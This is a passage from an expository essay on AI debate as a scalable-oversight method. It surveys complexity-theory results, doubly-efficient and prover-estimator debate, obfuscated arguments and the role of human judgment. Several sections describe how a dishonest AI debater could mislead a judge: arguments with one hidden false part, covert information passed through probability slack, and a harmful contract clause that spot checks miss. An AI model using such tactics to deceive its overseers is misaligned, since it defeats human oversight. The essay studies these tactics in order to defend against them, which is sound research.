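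P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve without help, for example whether a list of numbers adds up to a given total. NP is the class in which a prover can back up every correct "yes" with a certificate that H can check, such as a completed sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, though nobody has proved it.

A certificate works when one example settles a claim, but many claims can't be settled that way. For example, showing the judge, H, a chess move for White doesn't prove that the move leaves Black no safe reply, because the claim covers every reply. But if Alice chooses White's move x and Bob chooses Black's reply y, H only has to look at the resulting position. Logicians write the claim as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. H can settle harder questions if the debate has more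 turns.

| What H hears | What H can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) | P |
| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the right answer wins whenever both debaters play perfectly.

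A dispute about a long sum shows why. Suppose a company's ledger has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, and Alice adds £4,000 too much at entry 700,000. She states the final balance, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge cannot add up the whole ledger, so Alice has to state the balance halfway through, and Bob has to say which half contains a mistake. They then repeat this with that half.

| Round | Alice states the balance after entry | Her figure is | Bob disputes entries |
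|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | correct | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | £4,000 too high | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | correct | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | £4,000 too high | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | correct | 700,000 |

After 20 rounds, the judge looks up one entry and does one addition, without needing to know which of the middle balances were true. If Alice is lying, she can't hide it by choosing the middle balances carefully. Every disputed stretch starts with a correct balance and ends with a wrong one. If the balance she gives for the middle is right, the mistake is in the second half, and if it is wrong, the mistake is in the first. Bob can therefore always choose a half that contains a mistake. If Alice is honest and Bob is lying, every half he can choose is correct, and so is the final addition.

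The same procedure proves the theorem. A computer with S bits of memory, including the record of its place in the program, has at most 2^S possible states. If it runs for more than 2^S steps, it must repeat a state and will then loop forever. Any answer it gives therefore arrives within 2^S steps, and S halvings reduce a dispute about the whole run to a single step. In a PSPACE problem, S is polynomial in the length of the question, so the debate has polynomially many rounds, each statement describes at most S bits, and the judge checks one step. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could explore the whole tree of possible debates one path at a time, keeping only the current path in memory.

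In theory, amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE, because splitting questions to polynomial depth has the same power as a game with polynomially many turns. But in ordinary amplification a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right subquestion. Debate leaves that choice to a strong opponent, which helps when only one of thousands of possible subquestions exposes the mistake.

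### When honesty takes too long

Irving and colleagues say these theorems are only analogies. One reason is that an honest debater may need too much computation. Alice can add up a million entries almost instantly. But a program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps, and to state what the memory contains halfway through, Alice may have to run it. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years, while a liar can make up a halfway state almost instantly. A theorem about perfect play guarantees that honest Alice has a winning strategy, but not that any machine could carry it out.

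Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, fix this by limiting the honest debater's work. In their model, a problem takes T steps to solve. The honest debater must win using little more than T steps, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than either debater. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge. The halving procedure already meets the requirement if T is manageable, with the honest debater's work growing like T log T.

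The judge still has to read a full description of the memory in every round, which could be long. Cross-examination, an idea from *Writeup* (2020) by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, makes this unnecessary. A debater or the judge can question a fresh copy of either debater that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange. A liar's copies can't coordinate their answers, so Alice is in effect committed to one complete record of her work. In the resulting protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on.

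However, the theorem now covers only problems whose answers a person could in principle confirm by reading an argument of polynomial length from beginning to end, perhaps over many years. Whether the first player wins a given game of Go is a PSPACE question that may have no such argument. Bob also has to be able to find the wrong step. Here he can find it by redoing the calculation, but an argument in ordinary language may contain no calculation to redo. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* develops a different protocol for that case.

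### A protocol for judges who disagree

So far every step has had one right answer. But training on human judgment needs steps such as "Is this study clearly flawed?", on which reasonable people differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment by an oracle O, a black box that takes a small question z and answers yes or no. It in effect asks a randomly chosen person, so O(z) is yes with some probability. The proof treats that probability as the truth about z, even if most people are mistaken.

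Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's written plan tells the AI to collect studies, discard the clearly flawed ones and combine the rest. This plan is the program M, and it consults O whenever it needs a judgment. Alice claims that M answers yes with probability at least ⅔, and Bob denies it. They build up a record of M's run one entry at a time:

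1. Alice states p̂, the probability that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. For one study she says that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. They get 0.62 and 0.71.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves z = 0.33.
4. Alice records a yes if z is at most p̂ and a no otherwise. Here she records a yes, and the study is out.
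5. Bob may now stop the debate by objecting to this entry. If he doesn't, they go on to the next one.
6. If Bob objects, the judge puts the disputed question to r people and compares the share who say yes with p̂. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins. Here d is 150K, rounded up, where K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers.
7. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

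Steps 2 to 4 solve a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. Suppose a plan depends on 20 independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening. If Alice could choose the outcomes, she could make all 20 favor her. Each outcome would look plausible on its own, but the chance of all 20 occurring is less than one in a million. The steps prevent this by basing each outcome on the sum of two numbers, one from each player. One honest player is enough to make the outcome fair, because adding any independently chosen number to a random one and keeping only the fractional part gives a random result.

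The objection in step 6 catches only errors above a certain size, so Alice can shade every entry slightly in her favour without losing. Over a million entries, that could change the verdict. The proof rules this out by assuming that M is K-Lipschitz, which means that for every input x and every other oracle O′:

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here M^O is the plan run with the real people's answers, and M^O′ is the same plan run with answers from slightly different people. If no question's probability of a yes changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than Kδ. If Alice shades entries without being caught, she has in effect run M honestly on an oracle that differs from the real one by less than 1/d. The probability of a final yes therefore changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150, however many entries she shaded.

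Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics to show what the assumption excludes. The average answer to a survey hardly changes if each respondent becomes slightly more likely to say yes. But suppose M asks 1,000 people and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the report will be wrong 43% of the time. They argue, reasonably, that nobody should want such a statistic.

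The work's motivating example, a long contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions, is harder to dismiss. Suppose M approves a contract only if a person approves each of its 1,000 clauses. If everyone approves every clause, the contract is certain to pass. If each clause has a 0.1% chance of an objection, the contract passes only 37% of the time. K is then about as large as the number of clauses, and the theorem for uncertain judges gives no useful saving. M could instead put every clause to a hundred people and follow the majority, which makes the result stable again unless opinion on some clause is almost evenly divided. Such a division would be unusual for a contract but is quite likely for the donor kidney.

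### What "constant" promises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the number of human judgments as constant, because it doesn't grow with T. Their formula is r = 192 · d² · ln 100. For K = 1, d is 150, and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

That is the number of human answers needed to settle one objection to one entry. At a minute each, the answers would take about 166 working years. The number grows with the square of K, so if K is 2 it rises to about 80 million.

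Some of this number comes from slack in the proof. The paper advises readers to trust the constants in its Lean version of the proof, which differ from the printed ones. But most of the number comes from the tolerance in step 6. When K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. An opinion poll that accurate would need several hundred thousand respondents, whatever formula the pollster used.

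Without a debate, the researcher could run the plan once with real people answering every question. This takes at most T answers and gives the right verdict with probability above ⅔. The debate guarantees only that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and reducing the chance of error to about 2% would take a majority vote over 101 separate debates. The judge needs human answers only if Bob objects. Because of the constant, a disputed debate about a plan with a million steps and K = 1 needs about 20 times as many human answers as having no debate. The debate needs fewer only beyond about 20 million steps. Its advantage then grows without limit, and a plan with a trillion steps still needs only 19.9 million answers.

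"Constant" thus means that the number of human answers needed does not grow with the task, but that number can still be large. Where people agree on every answer, the earlier protocol applies and the judge asks one question. Real training would fall between these cases, and it would probably also use a reward model in place of most of the human answers, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

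The theorem also assumes very capable debaters. At every step, honest Alice must predict how people would answer to within 1/1,200 of the true proportion. She does this by sampling her own simulation of human judgment about 80 million times for each step of a million-step plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. During training, real people answer the judge's questions. Once the system is in use, they no longer do, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects.

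Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, work out another consequence of the tolerance for this protocol. Alice can report 75.0% or 75.1% for the caffeine study and win either way, so she can choose the figure for her own purposes, such as passing on information that the task doesn't call for. They show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if she reveals very little in each and the verdict is correct. They propose that Bob also check for errors that persist in one direction over many rounds, which limits this freedom but gives the judge more work.

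None of these worries is about whether the proof is correct. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* translates the main theorem on uncertain judges and its proof into Lean. It counts questions to the oracle but no other computation, so Lean has checked that the protocol gives the right verdict but not every claim about running time. Irving announced the formalization in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), where he called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

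### How little of the debate a judge must read

A judge also spends time reading. In a 1995 paper, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that, with the right debate format, a verifier that flips on the order of log n coins and reads a fixed number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

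In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much a judge who uses no randomness must read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge has to inspect, counting both the debate and the input. Their main theorem is that the problems needing on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing polynomial-length advice that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. So if a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle a question, some debate can settle it with a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits.

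The method is cross-examination again. Any judge's procedure can be written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. After the original debate ends, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit. Bob either accepts her values or gives the number of a gate where her output doesn't follow from its inputs. The new judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, and checks them against one line of a logic table. For a circuit with m gates, the new judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

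No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, k must be about 20 or more. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That figure is a little low by the paper's own formula, which gives a bound of 43 bits if the number of gates in the judge's circuit is the square of the input length, and 63 if it is the cube. Still, going from a circuit with as many gates as input bits to one with the cube of that number multiplies the gates by a trillion and adds only 40 bits to what the judge must read.

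The assumptions are stronger than in doubly-efficient debate. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and everyone knows the judge's circuit in full. We don't know the circuit of a human judge or, for practical purposes, of a large language model. The judge also never has to form an opinion, only to check a gate. The paper leaves open what happens with debaters whose computing power is limited, judges whose circuits are unknown, and questions about human values. It does establish that length alone is no obstacle, so if a human judge fails on a 10,000-page debate transcript, the reason will be that the decisive line is hard to find or hard to judge.

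### Judges as black boxes

Safety researchers might not need a second debater if the judge's circuit were known. A verifier with a complete mathematical description of a computation can check answers to any problem in PSPACE with one prover, even a dishonest one. Adi Shamir proved this result, known as IP = PSPACE, in 1992.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 7. A prover who lies about the computation has to defend the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so a verifier who tests one random point out of a million has at most a 10 in a million chance of missing the lie.

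Suppose one step of the computation depends on whether a person would find a contract clause unfair. A computer stores each clause as a string of zeros and ones, and a person can judge any real clause. But the random point can contain other numbers, such as 7, so it doesn't correspond to any clause and no person can judge it for the verifier. The proof therefore fails, and with some black boxes the theorem itself is false.

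The debate theorem relativises, which means that it remains true when all the parties can consult the same black box. In the ledger dispute, neither the debaters nor the judge needed to know how a step worked. They only compared the states before and after it, and at the end the judge carried out one step. If that step is a question for a person, the judge asks the person. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

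Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote that view and accept the goal, but try to reach it with one prover. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, properly motivated to oppose each other, and that one of them has to be truthful. Self-play helps with equal ability, since both debaters are the same model. The objection about truthfulness is slightly unfair, because the theorems prove that honest play wins rather than assuming an honest debater. But training still has to find the honest strategy, and the guarantee is no use if neither system plays it.

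Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no single-prover method can replace debate for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the box or the computation. In one setting, the box is a low-degree polynomial, which can represent a database but not realistically a person. In the other, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. If a verdict on a 10,000-clause contract would stay the same despite 100 wrong answers (ε = 0.01), the number of checks would be some modest multiple of 100.

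They consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn doesn't mean much. That is persuasive for a survey and for many plans that combine a lot of small judgments. But a single clause that signs away the company makes a contract bad, even if the other 9,999 clauses are good. A spot check of 100 clauses would miss the bad one 99% of the time, and the AI that wrote it would have no reason to mention it. A rival AI that had found the clause could win the debate by pointing to it.

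## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The rival AI can expose the bad contract clause only because it has found it. Likewise, in the ledger dispute, Bob could add up the entries himself, so he always knew which half contained Alice's mistake. But a liar can also build an argument in which both debaters know that some step must be wrong and neither can tell which one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they first encountered it in debates between people.

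### Debates about physics

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes organised debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that the first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument carefully but couldn't solve the problem themselves, which is roughly the position of a person judging a more capable AI.

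Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Steered the debate away from weak points | Both sides list claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
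| Used a vague word and chose its meaning later | The opponent can cross-examine a copy of the speaker that hasn't seen what followed |
| Raised the same question again and again | A debater pays part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities |

Nobody can copy a person, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the cross-examination.

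The rule about probabilities is less obvious than the others. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. Under the scoring rule the researchers adopted, the liar loses more in the two cases where the claim is false than it gains in the other 98.

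Irving told 80,000 Hours that the group found and fixed flaws in quick succession until they reached obfuscated arguments, and "they stuck on that one".

### One false part in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to construct false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false answer, F. She picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She then claims both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so her logic is valid. Since F is false, exactly one of her claims must be false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Her opponent, Bob, can't tell which because he can't settle A.

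Alice can defend either claim in a similar way. To support a claim S, she picks another unsettled statement B and makes two new claims:

- if B, then S
- if "if B, then S" is true, then S

Both parts are true if S is true, but if S is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round of splitting a false S therefore doubles the number of parts but leaves exactly one false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 parts with one false part among them. In a physics debate, Alice would choose parts that sound like the claims an honest debater would make.

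The 617-digit number RSA-2048 is a simpler example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have factors. Alice says it has none. She splits this into "it has no prime factor below X" and "it has no prime factor above X", and then splits those ranges again. At least one of her claims is false, but if Bob always knew which one to attack, he could factor the number, and encryption systems depend on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind his test. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they couldn't find a way to tell the dishonest ones from honest ones.

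### Why checking a few parts doesn't help

A judge who checks 10 of the 1,024 parts at random has about a 1% chance of picking the false one. She would have to check 512 to have an even chance. Suppose she starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be honest or lying. If all ten parts are true, she should raise the chance that Alice is honest only to 50.2%, because the dishonest argument would pass the same check 99% of the time.

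The judge could demand that Bob point to the error. But when Alice is lying, an honest Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, so he loses. If the judge accepts that answer instead, a dishonest Bob can give it whenever an honest Alice makes a long argument, and he wins. The judge can't tell the two debates apart, because in both she sees a complicated argument that Alice says is probably sound and Bob says probably isn't, and she finds no error in any part she checks.

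This would matter less if honest arguments were short or could survive a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano sketched some honest physics arguments, which had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the final parts was roughly 100% against 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which is hard for someone chosen for knowing little physics. These small differences matter because if an argument needs 30 independent parts and each has a 98% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 55% chance of being sound.

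Bob could try to persuade the judge that Alice's approach is suspicious. A physicist may well feel that one way of setting up a problem makes it needlessly messy. But that feeling comes from having solved many problems, and she may have no argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson to the same standard. The experiments don't show how common the problem is elsewhere, because the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

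### Beyond debate

The original hope was that debate could reach the right answer whenever there was an argument for it whose steps a person could understand, even if the full argument was far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that they could verify with that power. In complexity theory, this reduces the hope from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a prover can write out a proof of manageable length and a verifier who can toss coins can check it. Doubly-efficient debate accepts a limit of this kind. But if the debaters can write out the whole argument, developers could instead train a model to imitate a human and have it check every step.

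Amplification has the same weakness, even when the model isn't lying. A model may split a question into parts it doesn't know how to answer, answer them anyway, and give the overseer plausible-looking findings that support a wrong conclusion. She can't distinguish this from a good split that leads to the right conclusion by checking a sample of the parts. Irving thinks that any method of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, has a good chance of running into this problem once it goes beyond what people can reliably supervise. He points out that even a superintelligent model would have limits. It might be very good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding the counterevidence that should decide the matter.

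### Making the liar find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He becomes an estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in his probabilities. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
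2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule works out whether the claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new figures show that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
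5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2.
6. After d splits, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so the person's verdict at the end counts most.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of which need to be true. She and Bob both know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can say that the claim has a 0% chance of being true and that each part has a 90% chance. These figures are consistent, because he is certain that one part is false and thinks each equally likely to be the one. Alice now has to bet against him. Suppose she picks part 4, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. Nine times out of ten the part is true and she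 gains 0.1. The other time it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also gets her nothing, because she could profit only if she knew something about the parts that Bob's probabilities leave out. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares her to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer doesn't know where they are either.

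The proof extends this to more complicated arguments. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. He doesn't need much more computing power than she does, provided she splits each claim into very few parts. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

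Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In a comment on the post, Irving says that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. A stronger Alice could make arguments that she can follow but Bob can't.

Another gap between the theorem and a working system is that the proof constructs Bob by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training has to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt at this training, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model for both roles and questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn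 reliably. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training works, not just the size of the models. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations, since all the models were small and often split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims. Guan and Hou don't consider the result a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

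### True arguments that lose

Bob's vagueness protects him when Alice lies, but a dishonest Bob can also use it against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten parts are true and Alice knows it. Bob again gives the claim 0% and each part 90%. Alice correctly objects that 90% is too low for part 4, but it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits part 4 into ten parts, he can give each of them 99%, and after another split, 99.9%. The person at the end then sees an error of only a tenth of a percentage point, even though Bob gave a true claim 0%.

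The protocol therefore guarantees success only for honest arguments that are stable. Suppose each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

If a claim has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each part can add up to certainty that one is false. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. To deny the claim, Bob has to assign an average doubt of 25% to the favourable studies, which is a large enough error for Alice to profit from.

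The designers choose ρ in advance. If Alice is honest and her argument is stable enough, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers only a fraction P of questions correctly, a good Bob can limit her expected reward to about P/ρ^(d+1). With ρ set to 4 and three splits, the minimum for an honest Alice with a stable argument is 1/256, or about 0.004. In the ten-part example she gets only 0.001, though every part is true and she could defend any of them. The designers could set ρ to 10, but then the reward for honesty would fall to 1/10,000, which would provide very little signal for training.

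The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each part given the others. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version uses each part's overall probability instead.

Barnes was impressed by the formal work, but in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post she says that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The problem there was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that looked just like them, and the new protocol rejects both if they are unstable. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The paper acknowledges this and describes the protocol as erring on the side of safety. A liar gains nothing from an unstable argument, but some true answers also go unrewarded.

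How serious that drawback is depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. For mathematics, the paper suggests having debaters prove their claims in Lean and using the protocol only for the rest. That seems a good division where it applies, but it doesn't help with a long legal or engineering argument in which every step matters and nobody can write the steps in Lean. For empirical questions, Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent pieces of evidence always make a stable argument possible. But the judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Twenty studies may look like a stable argument even if they all use the same database and a mistake in it would overturn them all.

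### The price of a fragile argument

Fractional block sensitivity, an older quantity from complexity theory, also measures an argument's stability. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper shows that the two are equivalent, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence to design a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The quantity is defined for an argument together with Alice's answer for each part. Some sets of parts would reverse the conclusion if her answers to all of them were wrong. Each part gets a weight, so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts, and it equals ρ.

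The weights tell Bob where to look. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form one of those sets. Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, even if he has no idea which answers are wrong. The new protocol is built on this:

1. Alice splits the claim into parts and answers each. If her answers don't imply her original claim, she loses.
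2. Bob works out ρ for this split. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random using the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer by splitting it again.
4. After d splits, a person judges the last part. Alice wins if her answer was right.

The probability of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. The figures below are for three arguments that split into 99 parts in each of three rounds.

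| Argument | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | ρ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies agree, with 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | about 270 |
| Most studies agree, with 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 steps must be correct | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

Each of these arguments has 970,299 parts at the lowest level. For the last one, it would be cheaper to check them all.

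This protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but offers a stronger guarantee. Honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument and can answer every part. Bob can catch a false claim on any question by following one fixed procedure, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator has to adapt to Alice's strategy and his guarantee holds only on average. The random choice also avoids the factor of 2^(3q), which would have made 99 parts infeasible.

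Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgment as a black box. They assume that Bob is honest, cooperates with the judge, and can see every part of the argument. If the two consult human judgment m times in total, there is always some change to the human answers that would reverse the conclusion but that they would notice with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.98 × ρ^d consultations, which is about 57 for the 66-study majority and about 950,000 for the argument in which every step must be correct. A protocol can therefore spare the judge most of this work only by leaving it to Bob.

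The result gives less reason to hope that better rules will solve the problem of fragile arguments. The limit also applies to Chen, Kalai and Xi's single-prover method when it relies on robustness, because a result that still holds when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong has a ρ of at most about 1/ε.

In the original form of debate, Bob had to identify the false part himself. Li and colleagues warn that this may take far more computation than Alice needed to create the parts. This doesn't matter if both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, but Li and colleagues call it a serious obstacle when debaters have limited computing power, as they will in practice. Bob's random choice avoids the obstacle but requires many more debates when ρ is large. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or Alice's own computational limits.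 The other way to avoid the bound is to stop treating human judgment as a black box, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as the classical proofs require.

### How far oversight has to reach

Irving said in the 2026 interview that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". Jan Leike, lead author on the recursive reward modelling paper, had earlier questioned how much the problem matters. While leading alignment work at OpenAI, he wrote that he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely. He didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle for a while on the tasks that interested him most, above all alignment research. In his view, these methods, along with others, only had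 to work well enough to align AI systems that could do research at roughly human level, which could then help develop something better.

Christiano's position was similar in practice. He thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign at the time that such arguments were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems.

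The disagreement is about whether debate in its current form will work until something better replaces it, since nobody here claims that it scales without limit. The lack of trouble so far is weak evidence that it will last that long. Irving says that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays within a few turns, so they can't yet sustain the long arguments in which a flaw is easy to miss. He also thinks that most oversight experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect the problem. And he expects superintelligence within two or three years, which would leave little time to replace a method that works only "for a while".

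Leike's reply is most convincing for tasks like recommending the next experiment, where the AI can often give several separate reasons and the researchers can run the experiment and see the result. But if the AI argues that a new training method will keep a much stronger model honest, the argument may have thirty steps that all need to be right, and the researchers may be relying on it to decide whether to risk running the experiment at all.

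## Human judgment as the standard of correctness

Even if AI debaters could find every flaw in every argument, a debate would still end with a person answering a small question, such as whether a study is clearly flawed, and nobody would check that answer. The proofs hold without such a check because they define the correct answer as whatever people answer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are open about this, and write of their contract example that "correctness is defined by human judgement". The oracle that answers the plan M's questions also stands for outside information, such as search results or camera images. They call it O, though Irving later called it H. The right answer to a question is, by definition, the one M gives when H answers its questions, or M(H) for short. The theorem is then a conditional:

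*If the honest debater follows the protocol, and M is not too sensitive to small changes in people's answers, then the debate probably returns the verdict that M would have reached with H.*

The theorem does not show that the verdict is true, or that acting on it would be good.

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether fish farms should have to stun fish before killing them, which would raise prices by 2%. Its plan M has four steps:

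1. Collect the studies on how fish react to being killed with and without stunning.
2. Ask people which studies are clearly flawed, and discard those.
3. Estimate from the rest how much suffering stunning prevents.
4. Show the estimate to a sample of people and ask whether preventing that suffering is worth the extra 2%. Answer yes if most of them say it is.

If the debate works as the theorem describes, the government gets the same answer it would have got by carrying out the whole plan. If most people care less about fish than they should, that answer will reflect their mistake.

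Under this definition, some questions have no right answer. When judges disagree, M has to return yes more than ⅔ of the time if the right answer is yes, and less than ⅓ of the time if it is no. If step 4 asked only one randomly chosen person, and 55% of people favoured stunning, M would return yes 55% of the time and the theorem's guarantee would not apply. Asking 1,001 people and following the majority would make a yes almost certain, but it would also make M more sensitive to small shifts in opinion and require more resources for the debate. The person who wrote M has already decided whether a 55% majority should settle the matter, which is an ethical question.

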